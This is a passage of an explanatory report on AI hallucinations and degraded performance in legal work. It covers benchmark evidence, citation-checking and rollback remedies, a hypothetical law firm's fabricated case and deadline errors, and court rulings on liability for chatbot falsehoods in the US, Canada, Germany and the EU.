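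LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The comparison favors retrieval, but the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably discouraged it from abstaining. They also chose difficult questions, so the rates do not measure how often lawyers get a hallucinated answer in daily work. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about ±5 points for a rate of 17% and ±6.5 points for 33%.

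LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) fairly criticized the first version of the study for challenging an executive's claim about Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research after testing only Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns both products, had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access after the first results came out, and the researchers then added the tool.

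### Newer tests of legal research tools

All these tools are now old. In a newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 research questions without knowing which system had written them. In July 2025, ChatGPT with web search was 80% accurate, and the legal products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage were 78% to 81% accurate. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. All four systems scored higher overall than a group of lawyers working without generative AI.

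An accuracy of 80% does not imply a hallucination rate of 20%, because the other 20% includes incomplete answers and abstentions. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing, so the test does not show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, which may have kept weaker products out of the results.

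LLRX also describes a randomized trial with 127 law students that provides better evidence for retrieval. Work done with Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. Using o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, improved the students' analysis but introduced hallucinations.

The output of newer legal AI products still needs checking. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). One case cannot show how often such errors occur.

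### Checking each citation

A citation check should establish that the case exists, that its name matches the volume and page, that any quotation is exact, and that the judgment supports the claim. An index can be used to confirm the first two points with little effort. For academic references, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends checking the link or identifier, then the title and authors, then the details in other indexes. A person should review any reference that fails, because indexes have gaps.

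Those gaps can cause many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave the excerpts to AI agents. The test set had 132 correct citations that returned no results in CourtListener, a free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors overall, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 63%, and 76% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the full collection contained errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false in a careful brief with few errors. GPT-5 found only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

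Researchers who count fabrications can also mistake real references for fabricated ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own earlier finding that 17% of references in surveys of AI research were phantoms. The detection program had extracted and classified references incorrectly, and the corrected rate was about 0.14%. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that the ICLR 2026 conference rejected papers with confirmed fabrications but also found that its automated checker had a significant false-positive rate.

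An index can also contain a fake case. In June 2023, a judge sanctioned lawyers who had cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case ChatGPT had invented, and attached the fake case to the opinion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis imported the fake case's text and linked its citations. Within days, both replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

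Even a perfect index can't show that a case supports the argument it is cited for, so someone has to read the judgment. Demir's *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable. It cites a public tracker that had listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support.

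A second model can help decide which judgments to read first. Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when pplx-decider agreed, which cut wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4% and added about 1% to the cost. Unnecessary reviews, in which a person had to check a question although the right holding was there, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation does *k* times as much harm as an unnecessary review, the second model is worthwhile when

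$$9.4k + 12.7 < 18.4k + 3.0$$

or when *k* is above about 1.08. For a court filing, *k* is surely much higher. The person would also review some questions where the right holding really was missing, so the total workload is larger than 12.7%.

### Detectors that read a model's internal state

Developers can also train a small classifier on the network's activity as the network answers questions with known answers. The classifier then estimates whether a new answer is wrong. This takes little compute because the classifier needs only one answer, whereas semantic entropy needs several.

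Tan and colleagues found that such a classifier can catch many of the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses but may fail on questions unlike those in its training data. A detector warns of a likely error but does not supply the right answer, so the system still has to abstain, search or ask a person. This remedy mainly suits vendors and firms that run open models, because rented services rarely give customers access to the network's activity.

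### Undoing a capability loss

The quickest remedy for a capability loss is to restore a setting. If the vendor has lowered the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in March 2026, the firm can raise it again and rerun its saved tasks the same day. Answers will then take longer and use more computation.

If no setting explains the loss, the vendor can roll back to the earlier version. This restores the old weights exactly, which further training may not do, but it also removes any improvements. If the April update fixed four of the firm's old errors and introduced 12 new ones, a rollback brings back the four. If the vendor offers both versions, the firm could use March's for deadlines and April's for everything else.

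A customer can prepare for this by pinning a version, which means requesting an exact model instead of "the latest". The customer can then choose when to switch and test the new version first. But pinning may keep only the model's weights the same. The serving faults at Anthropic in 2025 made answers worse without any change to the model a customer had requested, and a vendor can also change the system prompt around a pinned model. Vendors also retire old versions, so a customer who pins will still have to test an update later.

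Rolling back an update restores service but doesn't show which change caused the problem. Engineers can find out by reversing the changes one at a time. Suppose the April update included new weights, an instruction to be brief, and a lower limit on attached files. With all three changes, the assistant gets 88 of the 100 saved deadlines right. Restoring the old file limit raises that to 95, while reversing either of the other changes leaves it at 88. The vendor can then restore the file limit and keep the rest of the update.

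This method can miss a cause if two changes each produce the same errors. If the brevity instruction and the file limit can each spoil a calculation on their own, removing only one will not fix it. Engineers should then start from the March version and add the changes one at a time.

When fine-tuning caused the loss, developers can retrain with general data mixed in, though this works better as a precaution during training than as a repair. Graham and colleagues tried it with their politically slanted economics models, and it restored the consistency of the models' answers to the level of the original GPT-4.1. They ran only a few trials, and the unmixed versions had not lost arithmetic ability, so the result does not show that mixing would have prevented that loss in the models that had it.

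Gradual release limits the harm from a loss that the vendor's tests have missed. Suppose the vendor sends 10% of deadline requests to a new version that gets 12% of them wrong, up from 4%. To detect the increase by the usual statistical standards, the vendor needs to check about 135 deadlines from the new version and 1,215 from the old. The new version would make about 11 extra errors, compared with 108 if it had handled all 1,350. A vendor with many customers could collect that many results quickly. The law firm calculates only about 100 deadlines a month and would need more than a year, so it should rely on its saved tasks instead.

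The vendor also needs broad evaluations before the release, because a small share of traffic may contain few examples of an unusual task. For that reason, several kinds of checks missed an Anthropic bug that affected sessions left idle for an hour.

### What happens when the remedy does not fit

Retrieval is the wrong response to some failures, including that bug. Claude Code was discarding its record of why it had made earlier edits. Searching for more documents would not have recovered that record, and the extra text could have made the model's reasoning worse.

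Raising reasoning effort can also backfire when a fact is missing. Thakur and colleagues found that, without retrieval, turning on reasoning made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to answer that they didn't know, and none more likely. The models more often answered that the thing in the question didn't exist.

A rollback does not teach a model facts it never learned, so it would help with citations only if the update had made them worse, for example by breaking the case search. The assistant invented *Harlan v. Port Meridian Freight* in March, before the update, so going back to the March version would restore the model that made the error. The rollback might also lose knowledge of recent judgments if the newer version's training data ended later.

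Successful abstention can look like a capability loss, as with GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy. In Demir's test, Jev was 9 points less accurate than pplx-decider, but Demir's figures imply that it gave a wrong citation on about 18% of all questions, compared with about 26% for pplx-decider. If a vendor responded to complaints about accuracy by training Jev to answer more often, accuracy and wrong citations might both rise, and the change would look like a repair if the vendor measured only accuracy.

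### The law firm's two problems

The associate first checks the court's records, which show that the cited case does not exist. The associate then starts a new conversation and asks whether any authority allows a late appeal, adding that "none found" is an acceptable answer. If the assistant still invents cases, and also did so in March, there is no earlier ability to restore. The firm should connect the assistant to a current database of judgments and have the harness block any citation that the search did not return. If the search fails, the assistant should report the failure and cite nothing.

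An automatic check can then compare each case name with its volume and page, and flag mismatches for a person to review. A lawyer still has to read every judgment cited in a filing. The firm should record how often the assistant declines to answer. If it declines many questions that the database can answer, the search or the instructions need work.

The firm first repeats some of the 12 failed deadline calculations with short files and the correct holiday list. If they still fail, it runs all 100 saved deadlines on the March and April versions, at both the old and new effort settings. If the March version gets 96 right and the April version gets 88 at both settings, the firm should use March for deadlines and ask the vendor to isolate the change. If April gets 96 right at the higher effort setting, the firm can keep the update and use that setting.

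Neither remedy deals with the 4 errors in 100 that the assistant made before the update. For those, the firm could have the assistant extract the date of judgment and the applicable rule, then pass them to an ordinary program that counts the days. The program will count correctly, but it will produce a wrong deadline if the assistant extracts the wrong date or rule. The paralegal should therefore keep checking both against the file.

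## Legal responsibility for fabricated statements

If a lawyer files a brief citing a case that an AI assistant invented, the court will want to know why nobody looked the case up, and has little reason to ask how the error arose. People harmed by a fabricated statement may also have a claim against the business that offered the chatbot to the public or the company that developed the model. These claims differ in what the claimant must prove, especially in whether they require proof that the defendant was at fault.

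### The duty to check before filing

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the position rests on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case with the invented *Varghese* decision, applied that duty to text from ChatGPT. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Nadia Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). He fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and required them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

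The court fined the two lawyers for their later conduct as well as the original mistake. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the judgments, also produced by ChatGPT. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, that Castel found bad faith because the lawyers "doubled down" instead of promptly correcting the record. A lawyer who admits the error at once is therefore in a better position than those in *Mata*, but has still breached the duty to check.

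*Mata* is the best-known early case but not the first. Eight days earlier, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a self-represented plaintiff who had cited invented cases, and ordered the plaintiff to pay fees and costs. In May 2023, an Australian court dismissed a self-represented man's appeal, which relied on fictitious authorities, but did not penalize him.

By 2026, even experienced lawyers and public officials were citing invented cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarizes a search of published judgments by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found at least 25 cases that year with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge. A senior Crown prosecutor also cited a case that did not exist. Two High Court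 judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

A lawyer can breach the duty to check without using AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted she had not checked them properly, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief and could not explain where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never determined their origin. The court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify the authorities they cite whether or not they use AI.

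UNC Law Library describes a change to one state's court rules that requires lawyers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The rule makes this duty explicit, though lawyers had little reason to doubt it after *Mata*.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. Its size has grown quickly:

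| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | 712 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

The first figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which also reports that courts issued about 90% of those decisions in 2025. The October figure comes from Vaquill, a legal software vendor, which counted 1,492 US decisions among the 2,184 (68%). Charlotin says his US coverage is especially strong because US court records are easier to obtain, so this share does not show that American lawyers are more careless than others.

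Charlotin's database includes a case if a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and it generally leaves out mere allegations. It therefore misses fabrications that nobody noticed, that a lawyer corrected before filing, or that a judge ignored. The database also does not record how many filings were prepared with AI, so its total of 2,334 cases cannot show how often such filings contain fabrications. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so the total does not measure lawyers' misconduct either.

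Different inclusion rules give very different totals. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 UK cases by October, including suspected as well as confirmed ones. A tracker's classification can also go further than its evidence. The Axis Intelligence database listed the Nebraska decision *State v. Smith* as a documented AI incident, even though it accurately recorded that the lawyer denied using AI.

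The number of new cases appears to be falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

The fall is plausible, but its size is uncertain because part of it may come from delays in recording cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, 1,390 of the 2,334 cases date from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. The database listed only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 of the older decisions later. He will probably find more from recent quarters too. Courts also take time to rule, so a decision from the autumn may concern a brief from the spring.

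### Businesses that deploy a chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

The customer claimed negligent misrepresentation before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him false information, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's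 website. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages.

Other courts do not have to follow the decision, because it came from a small-claims tribunal. The airline's chatbot may not have used a large language model, since the conversation took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on how the software produced the answer, so it applies to hallucinations too.

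The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in May 2026. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website. A user asked whether the company's two managing directors, doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were. In response to reworded questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments", two specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither man had any specialist qualification. A consumer association asked the court to prohibit the claims as misleading advertising.

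Aesthetify argued that no human had decided on the chatbot's answers, because it worked autonomously by calculating statistical probabilities. It said nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the error. It also said that an outside firm had trained the chatbot only on texts from Aesthetify's website, which did not contain the false claims, and that people know AI makes mistakes.

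The court ruled entirely against the company, Aesthetify. It held that the chatbot was a technical tool over which the company had enough control, whether or not anyone could explain a particular answer. The best evidence of this control was that Aesthetify had stopped the false claims after the complaint by adding an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for "specialist", and a filter that blocked the word in answers.

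DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes *Moffatt* and Hamm as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. That reading is fair, but it rests on only two cases, and the Hamm decision is not yet final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

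### Defamation claims against developers in the United States

Suppose the law firm's assistant tells the associate that a real lawyer, who has never been in trouble, lost her license for stealing from clients. The lawyer did not choose the assistant, agree to its terms or see its warnings. Her most obvious claim is defamation, the publication of a false statement that harms someone's reputation.

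The elements of defamation vary by state. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five for Delaware: a defamatory statement, publication to a third party, a reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. The plaintiff also has to prove fault, which usually means negligence if the plaintiff is a private person. A public figure must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. The term means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant bore ill will.

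*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. The ABA Journal reports that he asked repeatedly and that ChatGPT generated text accusing the radio host Mark Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its funds. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The journalist suspected an error from the start and confirmed it within 90 minutes.

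A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that it gave three independent reasons:

- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and knew that its training data ended before the lawsuit began.
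- Walters had not proved negligence or actual malice.
- He had no damages to recover. He admitted that the answer had caused him no actual loss, and he had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia law required for punitive damages.

Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the defamation claim so weak that the decision gives little guidance for stronger ones. That seems right, especially on warnings. OpenAI would have a much harder case to defend if a reader had seen no warning, believed the accusation and fired an employee over it.

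Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, made stronger allegations against Google. He listed 22 false statements that its AI tools had generated between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and a guilty plea over a shooting. He had complained publicly about earlier falsehoods in 2023 and 2024. He also wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and its legal department received both letters before the first of the 22 statements was generated.

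In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a Delaware court has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether he could possibly succeed. Adams found it possible that the letters had identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing. That would be evidence of actual malice. Google's warnings could not defeat the claim yet, because the court had no evidence of their wording or of who had seen them.

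The decision also shows that Starbuck had to prove little at this stage. He alleged that Google's AI had "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that it had a built-in bias against him. Google replied that he could not call the AI a constant source of falsehoods and then rely on its statements. Adams accepted both allegations for now, because the opposite inference would have favored Google. They would be very weak evidence at trial. A model can generate a precise number of users as easily as it generates a volume and page for *Harlan*, and nothing in the answer shows that it had access to records.

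Two points of Delaware law could make the eventual result differ from *Walters*. A plaintiff in Delaware does not have to show that the recipient believed the statement. The judge also treated a refusal to correct a known error as possible evidence of malice, whereas Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about the answer in advance.

US websites often rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects them from liability for content that other people provide. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), law professor Eugene Volokh and a colleague discuss why Section 230 does not protect a company whose own AI generates the falsehood. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, and it assumed for that motion that AI output can be defamatory. Courts may still have to decide the point in another case.

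As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Starbuck, the activist suing Google, had earlier sued Meta, but that case was settled and left no ruling for other courts to follow.

### German rulings on AI-generated statements

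German courts have been more willing to act against developers. The best-reasoned decision so far comes from a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026). When users searched Google for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", the results were topped by an AI Overview, Google's automated summary. It contained the answer "Yes" and accusations that the publisher trapped customers in subscriptions and operated under changing names. The overview had mixed the publisher up with unrelated companies, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

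Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. Under German case law, a search engine generally has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The court held that this rule did not apply, for several reasons:

- The overview answered in its own words and made claims found in none of its sources, so it was Google's own statement.
- Google controlled the system and could compare the overview with the pages behind it.
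- People can use the internet without AI Overviews, whereas they could hardly use it without search engines.
- If Google were not responsible, the publisher might have no one to sue, because the linked websites had never made the false claims.

Google also argued that users know they must not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. The overview was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to doubt it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

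Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, places the decision in a wider trend, with rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm reaching the same conclusion. In the Hamburg case, X's chatbot Grok falsely claimed that a German association received government money (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026). According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the common principle is that a provider loses the protection that search engines enjoy if readers understand the output as the provider's own statement.

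The trend is real but easy to overstate. The Munich publisher and the consumer association in Hamm sought injunctions, which German law grants without proof of fault. Damages would generally require such proof. The Munich court also left open whether a duty to check might arise only after a complaint. It did not have to decide, because the publisher had complained on February 2, 2026, and a similar overview appeared eight days later.

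| Case | What the claimant wanted | Effect of warnings or the chance to check | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Damages | None; the customer did not have to compare web pages | Customer won in 2024 |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Damages | Warnings helped to defeat the claim | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Hamm, Aesthetify | Order to stop | None | Association won in May 2026; appeal allowed |
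| Munich, Google | Order to stop | None | Publisher mostly won in May 2026; Google announced an appeal |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Damages | Not yet decided | Evidence-gathering can begin after the July 2026 ruling |

(Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it intended to appeal the Munich decision.)

### Complaints about inaccurate personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers another route, because it requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A wrong date of birth is enough for a complaint, and the complainant does not have to show a damaged reputation or that anyone believed the error.

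The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI in April 2024 because ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that blocking it would affect other information about the person. In March 2025, noyb filed another complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The answer also included true details, such as his home town.

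The GDPR's accuracy rule is hard to apply to these complaints because it suits a database, where someone can find and correct a wrong entry. A model that has never learned a date may generate a different one each time, so there may be no stored error to correct. But the GDPR also covers the answer itself, and a developer can often prevent an answer with a filter or by training the model to abstain. The practical dispute is therefore over which steps are reasonable.

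The GDPR protects only natural persons. In the Munich case, LG München I held that the two publishing companies could not use it, so they had to rely on the German law that protects a company's reputation.

### Does a known error rate count against the developer?

Everyone in these cases knew, or should have known, that language models make things up, and for lawyers this knowledge strengthens the duty to check. The *Mata* lawyers could at least say in 2023 that ChatGPT was new to them, but a lawyer who cites an unchecked case today has ignored years of published warnings. It seems fair to apply the same reasoning to developers, who knew about the problem first and publish their own error rates.

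Harm is foreseeable in the ordinary sense. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions a year about named people, and one answer in a million falsely accuses someone of a crime. Nobody can predict which answers will do so, but the developer should expect about 10 false accusations a year. The chance of a year with none is *e*⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Negligence law generally requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, and rarely the exact victim or moment.

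Walters claimed that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. According to the passages that Goldman quotes, the court answered that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Every newspaper knows that some of its stories will be wrong. If that knowledge were enough to prove negligence, OpenAI would be liable for every error no matter how much care it took, which would amount to strict liability.

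Developers can also argue that the user is better placed to prevent the harm, because the user can check the particular answer while the developer knows only the error rate. Liability based on known error rates could also discourage companies from measuring them. By contrast, AEI, a conservative think tank, argues that the outcome in *Walters* gives companies a reason to disclose their products' weaknesses and work on reducing them.

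These are good arguments against liability for every error, but they are less convincing as a defense for a developer that could have done more. Warnings protect the people who read them far better than the people the answer is about. A person falsely accused of embezzlement never accepted OpenAI's terms and can't make a stranger check ChatGPT's answer. In a brief described by Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters compared the company to a "neighborhood gossip" who adds that the story may not be true.

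Foreseeability also matters because it determines which precautions are worth taking. In a well-known formula from a 1947 US case, Judge Learned Hand treated a failure to take a precaution as negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. In the example above, say that a second check costs one cent per answer and prevents half of the false accusations, each of which does $10,000 of harm. Checking all 10 million answers would cost $100,000 and prevent $50,000 of harm, so leaving it out would not be negligent. But if only 10,000 of the answers accuse anyone of a crime, checking just those would cost $100 and prevent the same $50,000. A developer that knew these figures and did nothing would be hard to defend.

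The Georgia court used a different test, the care that a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would take. Walters lost on this test because he offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts "industry-leading". A better-prepared plaintiff could cite evidence such as Kalai and colleagues' comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini, which shows that a model can give far fewer wrong answers by abstaining more often. Goldman points out that the test would have courts judge OpenAI by an industry standard that the company, as the market leader, largely sets itself.

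A general error rate helps a public figure even less, because actual malice depends on what the responsible people knew about the statement. A specific complaint can give them that knowledge, which is why Starbuck's letters matter so much. Unfortunately, this standard may make actual malice harder to prove against a company that makes complaints hard to submit, or never passes them on to its engineers, than against one that reads them.

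On balance, a published error rate should count against both the user and the developer. For a lawyer, it is nearly enough to establish fault, since looking up a case takes minutes and the lawyer has promised the court to do so. For a developer, it shows only that some harm was foreseeable. The claimant must still show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution or ignored a specific warning. The user's duty does not cancel the developer's. The associate's failure to check *Harlan* would weaken the firm's claim against the vendor, but not the claim of a lawyer whom the same assistant had falsely called a thief.

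### Whether courts distinguish random from systematic errors

None of these decisions depended on whether the error was random or systematic. The distinction doesn't matter in the sanctions cases because an invented case misleads the court equally whether the model would invent it once or every time. The Nebraska court did not need to know whether a model was involved.

Two companies have used randomness as a defense. OpenAI suggested in *Walters* that "probabilistic" output can never really count as a statement of fact, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. The Georgia court ruled on the narrower question of what a reader with the journalist's knowledge would have understood. Aesthetify's argument about statistical probabilities failed. Its chatbot had given three different false titles in three answers, and the court in its case prohibited all three without asking why they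 varied.

Repetition can still matter as evidence of what a company knew. Four of the 22 statements Starbuck listed placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. If his letters mentioned that claim, Google would find it hard to explain why its AI kept repeating it. Other statements look more like arbitrary errors, such as the claim about a guilty plea over a shooting, which appears only once in the list. Google could argue that nobody could have predicted that a model would invent that story. Adams did not distinguish between repeated claims and arbitrary errors, and did not have to at this stage.

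A developer can catch many arbitrary errors with semantic entropy, which would weaken the argument that a random error is unavoidable. To limit computation, the developer could run the test only on serious accusations. The test would miss a false accusation that the model repeats every time, so the developer may learn of it only from a complaint. A filter like Aesthetify's could then block the accusation.

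## Legal responsibility for degraded performance

Suppose the paralegal fails to catch one of the assistant's wrong deadlines. The firm files a client's appeal one day late, the court refuses to hear it, and the client can no longer challenge a $200,000 judgment. The firm can prove with a calendar that the date was wrong, but to blame the April update, it also has to show that the assistant would have given the right date before the update.

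The client will probably claim against the firm first, because lawyers are responsible for meeting deadlines whatever tools they use. In England, a client can recover the value of a lost chance, so a 30% chance of overturning the judgment would be worth about $60,000. US courts generally require the client to show that they would probably have won, so a client with a 30% chance would recover nothing. Whether the firm can pass its loss on to the vendor depends mainly on their contract.

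### What the vendor promised and who made the change

If the vendor promised that the assistant would get 95% of deadlines right, it has broken that promise when the rate falls from 96% to 88%, whether or not the update caused the drop. The same drop would not break a promise of 85%. Many contracts give no figure, and the firm then has to rely on the vendor's description of the product, on duties the law adds to the contract, or on a term that restricts changes to the service.

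Several companies can affect one answer. The model's developer may have changed the weights, the vendor may have shortened the system prompt, and the firm may have chosen a lower effort setting to save money. The firm's contract is with the vendor, so the vendor would normally be responsible for the developer's change as well as its own, unless the contract excludes this. The vendor would not normally be responsible for a setting the firm chose.

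Developers often use contracts to limit their liability to the businesses that build on their models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a UK parliamentary report, concludes that large developers have far too much freedom to pass on liability in this way. These businesses are often less powerful than the developers and less able to prevent harm.

### Software as a product in EU law

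Product liability law lets a person injured by a defective product claim against the manufacturer without having a contract with it or proving fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, and member states have to write it into national law by December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A company that develops an AI system, or sells one under its own name, counts as the manufacturer. If another company's defective model made the system defective, the injured person can claim against both companies.

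The directive does not treat information as a product, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's answer is information or part of the software's operation. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the right time was two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

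A vendor could argue that a wrong date is also just bad information. A claimant could reply that software calculated the date, and the directive recognizes that software can cause damage "through its execution". The claimant's argument seems stronger for an assistant whose job is to calculate dates, but the directive's text does not settle the question.

### Why a lower success rate may not be a defect

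Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. Because the test is safety rather than fitness for use, an assistant that has become slow or bad at drafting is not necessarily defective.

Under the directive, a product is also not defective merely because a better one, including an update, is already on the market or arrives later. The March version's 96% therefore does not by itself make the April version defective at 88%. The claimant has to show that 88% is unsafe for the intended use. Conversely, an assistant that always had a dangerous error rate can be defective even though its performance never declined.

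An error rate of 12% would be very hard to defend if a clinic used a similar assistant to calculate when patients may take their next dose of a drug. Warnings helped OpenAI defeat the defamation claim in *Walters*, but a warning that AI makes mistakes would not be enough for the law to treat this assistant as safe. The vendor also could not defend itself by arguing that it had not expected the errors, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm this causes.

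US courts disagree about whether digital technologies are products. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) presents an article by Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University, who cites an online gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another. Duffourc also argues that the usual test for defects fits AI badly because it examines a product's fixed condition, whereas AI systems exhibit behavior.

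### Updates and the defenses open to a manufacturer

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The new directive removes this defense when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A vendor that runs an assistant on its own servers can update it for as long as it offers the service, so it cannot avoid liability for a faulty April update by proving that the March version was sound.

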